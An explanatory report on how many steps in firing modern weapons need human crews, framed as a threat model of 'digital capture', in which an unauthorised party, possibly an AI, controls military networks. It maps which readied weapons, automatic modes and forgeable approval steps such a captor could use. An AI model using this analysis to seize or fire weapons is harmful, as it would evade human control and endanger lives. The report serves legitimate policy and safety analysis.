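# How much of a modern arsenal can fire without human crews

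## What does it mean for a weapon to fire without a crew?

Weapons in a modern arsenal depend on people to very different degrees. Soldiers load and fire a field gun by hand. An electrical signal launches a missile from its tube in a warship's deck. A small attack drone flies to its target with nobody on board, but someone has to fit its battery and explosive first. Armed forces are now adding data links and artificial intelligence (AI) to all of these weapons, and as software does more of the work, it matters more who controls the software.

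The extreme case is *digital capture*, in which an unauthorised party, human or AI, controls military networks and software but not the people or the ground. Whether anyone could achieve this is a separate question. If someone did, what they could do would depend partly on mechanics, because some weapons would respond to a command at once, while others would first need people to load, fuel or drive them.

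### From the depot to the target

Most munitions start in a depot, packed and sometimes in pieces. People transport them to the unit that will use them and often have to assemble them there, for example by fitting a fuze to the nose of a shell or a warhead to a drone. The munition must then be loaded into a gun, rack or tube, and anything with an engine or a battery must be fuelled or charged. Arming removes the safety devices that keep the explosive inert in storage, for instance by pulling a pin, though many munitions finish arming themselves only after launch. Positioning puts the weapon within range of the target and points it the right way. These are all *physical steps*, which a person or a machine must carry out at the weapon.

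A crew may switch on the weapon at the launcher, or an operator may do it from a distant console. Someone then chooses a target, and someone, often a more senior person, approves the attack. These are *approval steps*, meaning human decisions that pass through a console or a network and move no object at the weapon. Depending on the weapon's design, firing may be a physical act, such as pulling a cord, or a signal sent by pressing a launch button. Steering a drone over a radio or cable link also counts as an approval step, because the pilot's decisions reach the weapon as signals (many missiles guide themselves and need no pilot). Afterward, someone has to do the physical work of reloading the launcher and repairing whatever broke or wore out.

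We sort the steps this way because a network can transmit decisions but can't do physical work such as loading a shell. If an approval reaches the weapon as a message, software that controlled the whole path might forge that message without any human having made the decision. But if a crew has to lift an artillery shell of more than 40 kilograms into the breech, a captor could only send them an order and hope that they obey.

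A physical step prevents software from firing a weapon on its own only while a person has to do that step. Once an army installs an autoloader, a machine that rams ammunition into the gun, a computer command can do the loader's job until the ammunition rack is empty. Approving a launch can also involve a physical step. If an officer has to turn a key at the launcher itself, a forged approval sent over the network would not be enough.

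The state of a weapon can matter more than its type. A *readied weapon* is already loaded, fuelled, armed, in position and in a mode where an electronic command is enough to fire it. People may have spent days preparing it, but they have nothing left to do when the command arrives. Someone who controls only the network can't fire the same type of missile if it is still in a crate. Readiness also declines as batteries drain and parts fail. Each shot reduces the *magazine depth*, the number of shots a launcher or unit can fire before someone must reload it, so a weapon that can fire now without a crew may well be unable to fire a second time.

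### Crewed, remotely operated, automated, autonomous

In ordinary speech, people confuse where a weapon's operators are with what they decide. A *crewed weapon*, such as a tank, works only with people on board or beside it. An *uncrewed weapon* has nobody on board, though it may still need many people to prepare, pilot and repair it. It is a *remotely operated weapon* if a person steers or fires it over a radio, cable or satellite link. "Automated" is the loosest of these terms. It applies to any step that a machine carries out by a set routine, so a weapon can be automated in one step and manual in the next.

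The official US definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The wording has barely changed since 2012. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

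A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Academics tend to speak instead of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", terms that Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches to semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, respectively.

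All of this concerns targeting. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the definition "functional, not physical", which seems right. The definition does not depend on who assembled, fuelled, carried or activated the weapon. A drone that needed fifty mechanics before every flight would count as autonomous if it then chose its own target, while a launcher left unattended for a month would not if an operator on another continent picked each target.

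The rest of the directive fits this reading. It covers armed platforms with people on board as well as remotely operated ones, so a destroyer with a full crew can carry an autonomous weapon. It also requires the armed services to develop training and logistics support for autonomous systems, which would be odd if "autonomous" meant that no people were needed. The Army's guidance of 1 October 2026 also supports this reading, since it orders both new autonomous formations and more career fields for soldiers who work with robots and uncrewed systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

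Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These approvals determine whether the Pentagon builds and fields a weapon, and are not part of the firing sequence. The directive also requires hardware and software that resist tampering, in proportion to what an unauthorised party could do with the system. Digital capture assumes, for the sake of argument, that such protections have failed.

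It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No one has defined that phrase precisely. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the circumstances.

A weapon's category can depend as much on how a military chooses to use it as on its engineering. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself under supervision. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. This is a concern for digital capture because, to the extent that the limit is a procedure or a software setting, a single approval step is all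 that prevents the drone from choosing and attacking a target by itself. The interview, as cited, does not make clear how Anduril enforces the limit.

Weapons that choose their own targets also predate the current excitement about AI. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s, and arguably met the definition. The evidence on newer systems is thinner. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security cites reports that it can find, select and attack a target with no operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the same paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U's full autonomy is therefore best treated as unconfirmed.

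### The rewrite that NSPM-11 ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Its instructions on content are brief. The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes keeping AI systems controllable, meaning that it is possible to monitor what they do and take corrective action. The memorandum contains no new definition of an autonomous weapon.

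Searches of public sources up to early December 2026 found no revised directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2 December 2026) describes the Pentagon's plans for a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots, including further guidance on robotics career fields, but doesn't mention a revised directive. This is weak evidence that none exists. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it. It had revised its doctrine on choosing targets that April without telling the public, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Until a new version becomes public, the 2023 directive is the one to work from.

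In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law and require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the final bill would keep the Senate language.

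### Is targeting software a weapon?

Bondar and Mande want the rewritten directive to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They argue that the software that now fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets will soon choose and attack targets with no operator involved. Such software would fit the directive's existing definition, but people still apply that definition to the drone or missile at the end of the chain. Bondar and Mande cite NSPM-11, which treats AI as a stack of layers and calls for controllability in the AI systems themselves.

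Just Security, in July 2026, favored sharpening the existing definitions over replacing them. Its main example is the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, it is doubtful that the commander's original decision still covers each attack.

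The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since Just Security also concedes that autonomy may shift from the single weapon to a network of connected systems, and that AI agents which plan attacks have no clear place in the present categories. Bondar and Mande's broadest wording also has a drawback, because it would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. Read literally, that might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The 2023 directive already covers some software, since its semi-autonomous category includes weapon systems that cue and rank potential targets for an operator. But it excludes anything that is not a "weapon system", so whether a free-standing targeting program falls inside the rules depends on a term that is defined only in a separate Pentagon dictionary. The case for a change looks strong on that narrow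 point.

Bloomberg reported that the revised targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a human starts the action. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two accounts can both be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine covers future systems.

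The wider definition is more useful to anyone worried about digital capture because it focuses on the targeting software, and whoever controlled that software could direct many weapons at once. Under either definition, however, some of those weapons still need a person to load them before they can fire.

### Three weapons, step by step

The same sequence can work very differently for a towed howitzer, a missile in a *vertical launch cell* (a tube in a warship's deck that stores one missile, or a few small ones, ready to fire) and a *first-person-view (FPV) drone* (a small, cheap attack drone flown by a pilot who sees through its camera). The entries are typical, but individual models vary.

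| Step | Towed howitzer | Missile in a launch cell | FPV drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Physical: truck and crew | Physical: delivery to port | Physical: by vehicle or on foot |
| Assembly | Physical: crew fits the fuze | Physical: done at factory or depot | Physical: technician fits the warhead |
| Loading | Physical: shell and propellant, every shot | Physical: crane, in port | Done with assembly |
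| Fuelling | None for the gun | Done before delivery | Physical: a charged battery |
| Arming | Physical: crew sets the fuze | Mostly automatic, after launch | Physical, at or near the launch point |
| Positioning | Physical: crew sites and aims the gun | Physical: crew sails the ship | Physical: team sets the drone down |
| Switching on | Little to switch on | Approval: console | Physical: battery connected |
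| Choosing a target | Approval | Approval | Approval: pilot's screen |
| Approving | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Firing | Physical: a pulled cord | Approval: launch signal | Approval: pilot's take-off command |
| Guiding | None for an ordinary shell | The missile, sometimes with the ship's radar | Approval: pilot, over the link |
| Reloading | Physical | Physical | None: the team prepares another drone |
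| Repairing | Physical | Physical | Physical |

The howitzer is a fully crewed weapon. Someone who seized its fire-control network could send it false coordinates, but the gun would not fire until soldiers aimed it, loaded it and pulled the cord. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unguided munitions, so it does not cover the ordinary shell.

People finished the heavy work on the missile in port, perhaps months earlier. Once the launcher is in a mode to fire, only a choice of target, an approval and a signal remain, so the missile is the clearest example of a readied weapon among the three. But it sits in a crewed ship, where sailors supply the power and steering and could cut the power off. Its official category depends on how it is used. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target. If the ship's defences pick out incoming missiles by themselves under supervision, the system is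 autonomous, but the directive exempts that kind of defence from senior review.

A single FPV drone strike takes three to six people by CSIS's count, including an engineer who prepares the payload, even though the drone is uncrewed, remotely operated and looks like the most software-driven weapon of the three. The directive's exclusion for munitions that an operator guides manually seems to cover a drone flown by hand all the way to impact, while one that homes in by itself on a target the pilot has chosen would be semi-autonomous. An FPV drone becomes a readied weapon only when it is armed and powered at a launch point within range, and its battery drains while it waits. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to hit airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, those drones could correct their course after losing the pilot's signal. People still had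 to bring them within range first, because they could not have flown there from Ukraine.

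## Which weapons already fire automatically or from an empty launcher vehicle?

Some weapons that entered service in the 1980s can fire without a person ordering each shot. Once a crew switches one to automatic, software picks the target and fires, and the crew steps in only to stop it if it picks the wrong target. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a paper for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, describes the older weapons of this kind as mostly defensive, often fixed in one place with their operators beside them, and limited to a few types of target. Other weapons still need a person to order each shot, as missiles in a warship's launch cells normally do, but that person can be some way from the launcher. The US Marine Corps' NMESIS, for example, fires anti-ship missiles from a truck that has no cab.

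### How an automatic engagement works

In air defence, the cycle starts when a radar detects an object. Software joins successive radar echoes into a track, which gives the object's course, height and speed. It then compares the track with stored profiles to classify the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The system also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio challenge, which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Software then ranks the threats, typically by what they are heading for and how soon they will arrive, and calculates which launcher should fire and when. The radar keeps tracking after the shot, and the system can fire again if the object is still coming.

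Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) traces this machinery to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the later fear of an atomic air attack on the United States. By the late 1950s, the SAGE network could generate tracks automatically and show operators which defences were within range of each one, but people still gave the order to engage.

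The automatic modes of the 1980s removed the need for an operator to authorise each shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot air defence system, compares the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

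Nobody has to touch the weapon during this cycle. Beforehand, people drive or sail the launcher into place, load it, connect the power and install the right codes.

### Defences for ships, cities and tanks

Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger* (Hall, 2015) compares it to a household alarm and calls it semi-autonomous, because a person must switch it on before it can choose what to attack and when. Under the Pentagon's definition, it looks more like an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, since nobody selects the individual missiles it shoots at. Sailors supervise it from inside the ship, and other sailors fill its magazine and service the gun beforehand.

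The Aegis combat system links the radars, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. According to Work, its automatic mode is for raids too large for human operators to handle, and crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. The missiles are already in the ship's launch cells, so sailors don't have to load anything during an attack. But a crew must first bring the ship to the right place with working radars and suitable missiles on board.

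Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets before they reach populated areas. Hall writes that its computers decide whether to fire at each rocket and need no human intervention, although a crew can switch to manual operation. Hall's article is a short popular round-up that describes what Iron Dome can do more than how Israeli crews run it, so it is weak evidence that they normally leave each launch to the computer. Soldiers still have to set up the radar and load the launchers beforehand.

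Active protection systems on tanks, such as Israel's Trophy, fire automatically within a fraction of a second. Radars on the turret detect an incoming rocket or missile, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and a launcher fires at it when it is a short distance from the tank. No crew could approve each shot in that time, so the crew decides only whether to switch the system on. They or their mechanics also have to load it before the tank goes into action. Someone who captured only this system would gain little offensive power, because it has a very short range and responds to things flying at the tank.

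### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its use in Iraq is this report's best-documented case of automatic operation going wrong. Operators supervise it from a control station with each battery and a coordination centre at the battalion. Before a battery can fire, soldiers have to move it into position, set it up and load its launchers.

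A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with instructions not to use automatic mode. Crews switched that mode on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step. In Hawley's view, the apparent success made the Army overconfident, and it went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

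During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot fire units, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee. These units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The Royal Air Force inquiry, published in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit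 the aircraft's descent. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. When the battery sent a challenge and got no reply, its soldiers launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

They had about one minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

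Unfinished preparation also contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace around them. Their system also lacked one set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery was operating while cut off from headquarters. People launched the missile that killed the Tornado's crew, based on a label that software had given the aircraft.

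The second case comes closer to software firing by itself. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so the batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had looked at the target again. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that resembled a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or did not remember, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

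US Central Command's public summary described the decision differently. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries misidentified the jet and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details. The accounts might describe the same order, since Hawley says that bringing the launchers to ready amounted to an order to engage. But only in Central Command's version did anyone mean to fire at that moment.

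*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units involved friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties, so these two losses amount to one for every 20,500 flights (own arithmetic). Two events are too few to establish a reliable rate by either measure, but the 18% is more worrying for anyone deciding how far to trust the system when it recommends a shot.

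The Board blamed the IFF equipment, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, and the weak data links between air defence systems. It also criticised the "largely automatic" operating protocol and said operators had learned to trust the software. Such a protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews faced nine missiles in 30 days and thousands of friendly flights for each missile. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that traced part of the problem to 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, during which some of the officers' skills in tracking other air traffic had "atrophied".

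After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing at anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, though Hawley considered the training still too short. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

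### Sentry guns and loitering munitions

The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun built by a Samsung subsidiary and used in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. According to Hall, it uses heat and motion sensors to detect people up to two miles away and can shoot anyone who does not respond to a spoken warning. A human operator normally controls it but can switch it to automatic. This design is more troubling than Phalanx because it targets people, who may be lost or surrendering, rather than incoming missiles. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, mentions only South Korea's "development" of a gun that can fire without a human gunner. Neither source gives the number in service or reports a case of automatic fire. Soldiers would still have to install and load the gun and aim it to cover its sector.

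A *loitering munition* flies over an area looking for a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, an early example, hunts radars, and the related Harop carries a camera. According to Communications of the ACM, the Harop can attack targets it detects even after the soldiers who launched it have left. That may be true of one of its modes, but the claim is a single sentence in a general article.

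The newer Mini Harpy combines the Harpy's radar detection with the Harop's camera. Kayser reports that a person watches its video feed, approves the strike and can call it off until the last moment. But the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, also advertises a "fully autonomous" option without making clear what it involves. Kayser thinks this most likely means the munition would find and attack a target without approval. He also warns that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point while others play it down, so brochures are an unreliable guide to what a weapon does.

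The Mini Harpy weighs 40 to 45 kilograms, carries an 8-kilogram warhead and can fly for two hours over a range of 100 kilometres. It launches from a canister on land, on a ship or on a helicopter. People have to load the canister and get it within range, but once it is there it could be a readied weapon. Unlike Phalanx, the Mini Harpy can travel a long way to its target. If its automatic mode works as Kayser suspects, software would control an offensive weapon.

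The US military has been wary of weapons like this. LOCAAS, a munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly about 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared it would attack the wrong thing, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

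### Missiles whose crew is somewhere else

Most of the missiles on a modern US cruiser or destroyer sit below deck in vertical launch cells. Each missile arrives in a sealed canister, which slides into the cell and also serves as the launch tube. An operator in the ship's control room, or the Aegis combat system in automatic mode, sends the order to fire over the ship's network. The launcher's electronics open a hatch, and the rocket motor ignites while the missile is still inside the ship. An engineer told Maritime Reporter (2025) that this is why the cells need a special system to manage the exhaust.

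Nobody has to stand near the cell during any of this, but a procedure requiring someone in the control room to turn a key would add a physical step.

An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer, the US Navy's most common large surface warship, has 90 or 96 missile cells, depending on the version. The Navy does not publish how many contain missiles on a given day. Workers load the cells manually, using heavy equipment. In a 2023 exercise reported by SeaWaves, civilian mariners secured the destroyer USS Porter alongside a supply ship and operated the crane. In October 2024, the Navy used an empty canister to test a device for reloading at sea on the cruiser USS Chosin.

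The Navy-Marine Expeditionary Ship Interdiction System (NMESIS) applies the same separation on land. Its launcher is a light military truck with no cab or seats that carries two Naval Strike Missiles. Shephard Media's *NMESIS hits the target during exercise* describes a robotic vehicle that Marines steer with a controller, and Janes, a defence publisher, calls the chassis "essentially a tele-operated" truck. The truck also has self-driving software. A Marine section chief called NMESIS "an autonomous missile system" in Naval News' *The Philippines meets its NMESIS in Balikatan exercise*, but the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by who selects the target, so self-driving alone does not make a launcher one.

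In a live firing in Hawaii in 2021, people selected the target. Sensors detected a ship, then Marines identified it and worked out how to hit it, according to the U.S. Marine Corps. The launcher raised its tubes and fired a missile, which flew more than 100 nautical miles to its target.

With the first launchers they received, Marines had to relay firing data by hand from one system to another, a practice they call "swivel chair fires", according to Marine Corps Times' *This unit will be the next to field the Corps' ship-killing missile* (2025). An upgraded version sends the data digitally, which is faster and more accurate. It also removes a chance for a person to notice a strange order. The upgraded launchers were due to start replacing the originals in 2026.

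The Marine Corps has fielded few NMESIS launchers so far. The 3rd Marine Littoral Regiment in Hawaii received its first in November 2024, and the 12th, on Okinawa, formally received its own in June 2026, according to the Marine Corps announcement *NMESIS and MADIS arrival on Okinawa* (Ladd, 2026). The Hawaii regiment has six launchers. Okinawa was due to get six as well under an April 2025 plan, but the 2026 announcement does not give the number that arrived. If all six did, the two regiments have 12 launchers, with room for 24 missiles (own arithmetic). That would be just under 5% of the 261 launchers that the Corps then planned to have by 2033. The Corps may own others, since Marine Corps Times reported that about four dozen were on order and that one was meant for a training school.

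A full battery will have 18 launchers, with three in each section, according to Naval News' *U.S. Stations Marine Anti-Ship Missiles in the Western Pacific* (2026). The outlet's account of the Balikatan exercise instead describes a section as one launcher with a leader vehicle and a command vehicle. The Marines are also getting another version. The 2026 budget paid for 36 of its launchers, with deliveries from 2028, according to Naval News' *U.S. Marine Corps Abandons Tomahawk Missiles, Doubles Down on Extended Range NMESIS* (2025).

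A launcher with no one inside still needs people to transport, load and operate it. At Balikatan, held in the Philippines in April and May 2026, an Air Force transport plane delivered NMESIS to the airfield at Basco in the Batanes Islands, where six Marines operated it. For a single launcher, that is three people per missile (own arithmetic), not counting the aircrew, the headquarters or whoever found the target. A U.S. Marine Corps (2024) photo caption describes Marines walking two launchers out to a cargo aircraft for airmen to load. Marines also have to fit the missiles. Once the launcher is loaded, in position and powered on, however, firing requires only a target, an approval and a signal, as with a missile in a ship.

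### Do supervisors decide anything?

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, doubt that people can control weapons that work at machine speed. They expect overloaded officers to approve decisions in batches, defer to the software or change its settings without permission, until human control is only an illusion. Their main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

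Lavender is an imperfect comparison with air defence because its users were working through a long list of targets and their commanders could have given them more time, whereas nobody can slow down an incoming missile. But the Tornado case supports the objection quite well. The soldiers who approved the launch were in a poor position to reject it, because they had a minute to decide, a label from the software and little independent information, and they had been trained to trust the system and engage early.

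Work gives the common reply that people still make the decision, only sooner. A person chooses when to activate an autonomous weapon, which then selects its target within limits that people have set. This argument has some merit, since the original instruction to keep Patriot out of automatic mode and the Air Force's later restrictions both affected what the batteries could shoot at, and neither required anyone to think faster than a computer. Leaving each shot to people also doesn't guarantee a better result. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames commanders overloaded with information and suggests that better automation might have prevented it.

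The reply holds only if the people giving orders know which mode the weapon is in. According to Hawley, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case was not thinking about the mode. Somebody had chosen automatic mode, but that did not protect the pilot from an order the director thought was harmless.

Putting a weapon in automatic mode is itself a way of approving fire. If the mode is a software setting, whoever controlled the software might be able to change it. But if a sailor has to turn a physical switch on board before Phalanx can fire, someone who controlled only the network would need that sailor's help. Public descriptions rarely make clear how the mode is selected, and the method probably varies between weapons and even between versions of the same weapon.

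## How many people does an uncrewed drone need?

Hitting one target with a first-person-view (FPV) drone typically takes three to six people, according to a 2026 CSIS description of Ukrainian and Russian teams. Each drone has its own pilot, even when several attack together. An operator watches the feeds from other sensors and from electronic warfare equipment, which detects and jams radio signals. An engineer prepares the explosive payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

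Other accounts describe a smaller team. A Ukrainian drone commander interviewed for Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* described a basic three-person crew of a pilot, a spotter and a technician. RSI Europe, a Lithuanian drone company, calls the spotter a navigator and says he leads the team. He gets target data from an operations centre and directs the pilot by landmarks, such as a tree or a building, because an FPV camera has a narrow view and the pilot may never see the target directly. The explosives engineer mounts the payload and connects the drone's systems. The counts probably differ because CSIS includes a commander and a sensor operator, who may be elsewhere and working with several crews.

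The pilot, the navigator and the commander carry out approval steps. The engineer and whoever carries the drone to its launch point do physical work. But these jobs overlap. A Ukrainian trainer told C4ISRNET (*Of fiber optics and FPVs*, 2025) that FPV pilots also have to be a bit like engineers, since they must repair the drone in the field. He estimated that training a new pilot to beginner level takes at least three months.

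The three to six people needed for a strike can prepare another drone and fly again the same day, so a stockpile needs fewer than three to six people per drone. How many drones a team can use depends on how fast it can do this. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. Even at 200,000 a month, people would have to prepare more than 6,600 a day (own arithmetic), although some of those would be reconnaissance drones with no explosive to fit.

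More people work behind the front. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), in a paper for the London School of Economics, use "the crew" for the whole network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools that keeps Ukraine's drones flying. They argue that a country that buys the drones without building such a network should not expect Ukraine's results. Their crew is too broad to count. Most of its members could stop work for a week without preventing a launch, but a stoppage of several months would matter a great deal, because drone designs change quickly and pilots need retraining.

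### Drones' share of strikes and casualties

Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* reports that drones inflict up to 90% of Russian casualties. Neither says who measured its figure or how, so both figures are best treated as rough.

The two numbers also measure different things, so one can't confirm the other. CSIS counts missions by both armies, including those that miss, while The Week counts dead and wounded Russians. The Week's "up to" also suggests a maximum, perhaps from one month or one part of the front. An artillery barrage could count as one mission and wound twenty people, while it might take twenty FPV drones to wound five. Drones also film their attacks, which makes their victims easier to count than those of shells and may push both estimates up.

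Even if the true shares were 20 points lower, drones would still carry out most of the attacks. Neither figure measures what share of an arsenal consists of drones. But they do mean that most of the fighting in Europe's largest current war is done with uncrewed weapons, the most common type of which takes several people to operate in each attack.

### The Reaper's mechanics

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large US drone armed with missiles and bombs. Its crew usually flies it from the United States over a satellite link. CSIS's 2021 brief *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* gives the staffing of a typical *combat line*, a group of four aircraft that keeps at least one over a target at all times. Each line needs about 49 people at the control centre and 59 at an airfield closer to the fighting. That is about 108 people, or 27 per aircraft (own arithmetic).

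Only 26 of the 108 people fly the aircraft or operate its cameras and other sensors. The control centre has ten pilots and ten sensor operators, who work in shifts, and the airfield has three of each. More than half of the 108 are maintainers, who outnumber the pilots and sensor operators combined by at least two to one (own arithmetic). General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped to pay for the brief. That is a reason for caution about the brief's case for buying more such aircraft, but less so about its staffing figures, which don't make the Reaper look good.

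Control of a Reaper passes between crews twice during a mission. In the Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, Clausen describes how a crew at the airfield takes off using a direct radio link, switches on the satellite terminal and hands control to the crew in the United States. At the end, the airfield crew takes the aircraft back and lands it. The airfield crew is needed because a signal takes about half a second to travel to the aircraft and back by way of a high satellite, which is too slow for a pilot landing by hand.

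The Air Force keeps pilots at the airfield partly by choice. The Army's version of the older MQ-1 drone takes off and lands automatically. According to the 2021 brief, the Air Force could do without pilots and sensor operators at the airfield if it fully adopted the same technology and also taxied its aircraft remotely. That would remove six of the 59 people there. The maintainers would have to stay because they can only repair an aircraft where it is parked.

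An old item in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a larger total for the same kind of patrol, about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper. It also quotes an Air Force spokesman who gave a figure of around 260 for the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, including some 160 people who analyse its images. Analysts and other support staff may account for the gap between 108 and 170, since the lower number covers only people who belong directly to the unit.

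*Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, a second Air Force article (Clausen), reports that the Air Force was flying 60 of these patrols a day, with staff from more than 30 career fields. At 108 to 170 people each, the patrols would have needed roughly 6,500 to 10,200 people (own arithmetic). Many of those fields, such as weather forecasting and intelligence, supply information. The aircraft could physically fly without them, but its crew would have a worse idea of where to send it.

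The Reaper has no pilot on board, but it needs about as many people as some crewed aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) compares aircraft using notional squadrons of 12. On that basis, according to the 2021 brief, the Reaper's staffing is within the lower end of the range for crewed bombers, fighters and transport aircraft. The brief also found that the Air Force spends about as much on personnel for each Reaper as for each F-22 fighter. However, the Reaper flies far more hours a year, which makes it cheaper per hour.

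Someone who had captured the control software could not use a Reaper on the ground until a crew armed, fuelled and started it. One already in the air and carrying missiles would be ready to use. It might stay up for 16 hours or more in total, so the captor could have many hours to use it, but could fire only the weapons it had left. It would then need an airfield and willing mechanics before it could attack again.

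### Launching a Shahed or a LUCAS

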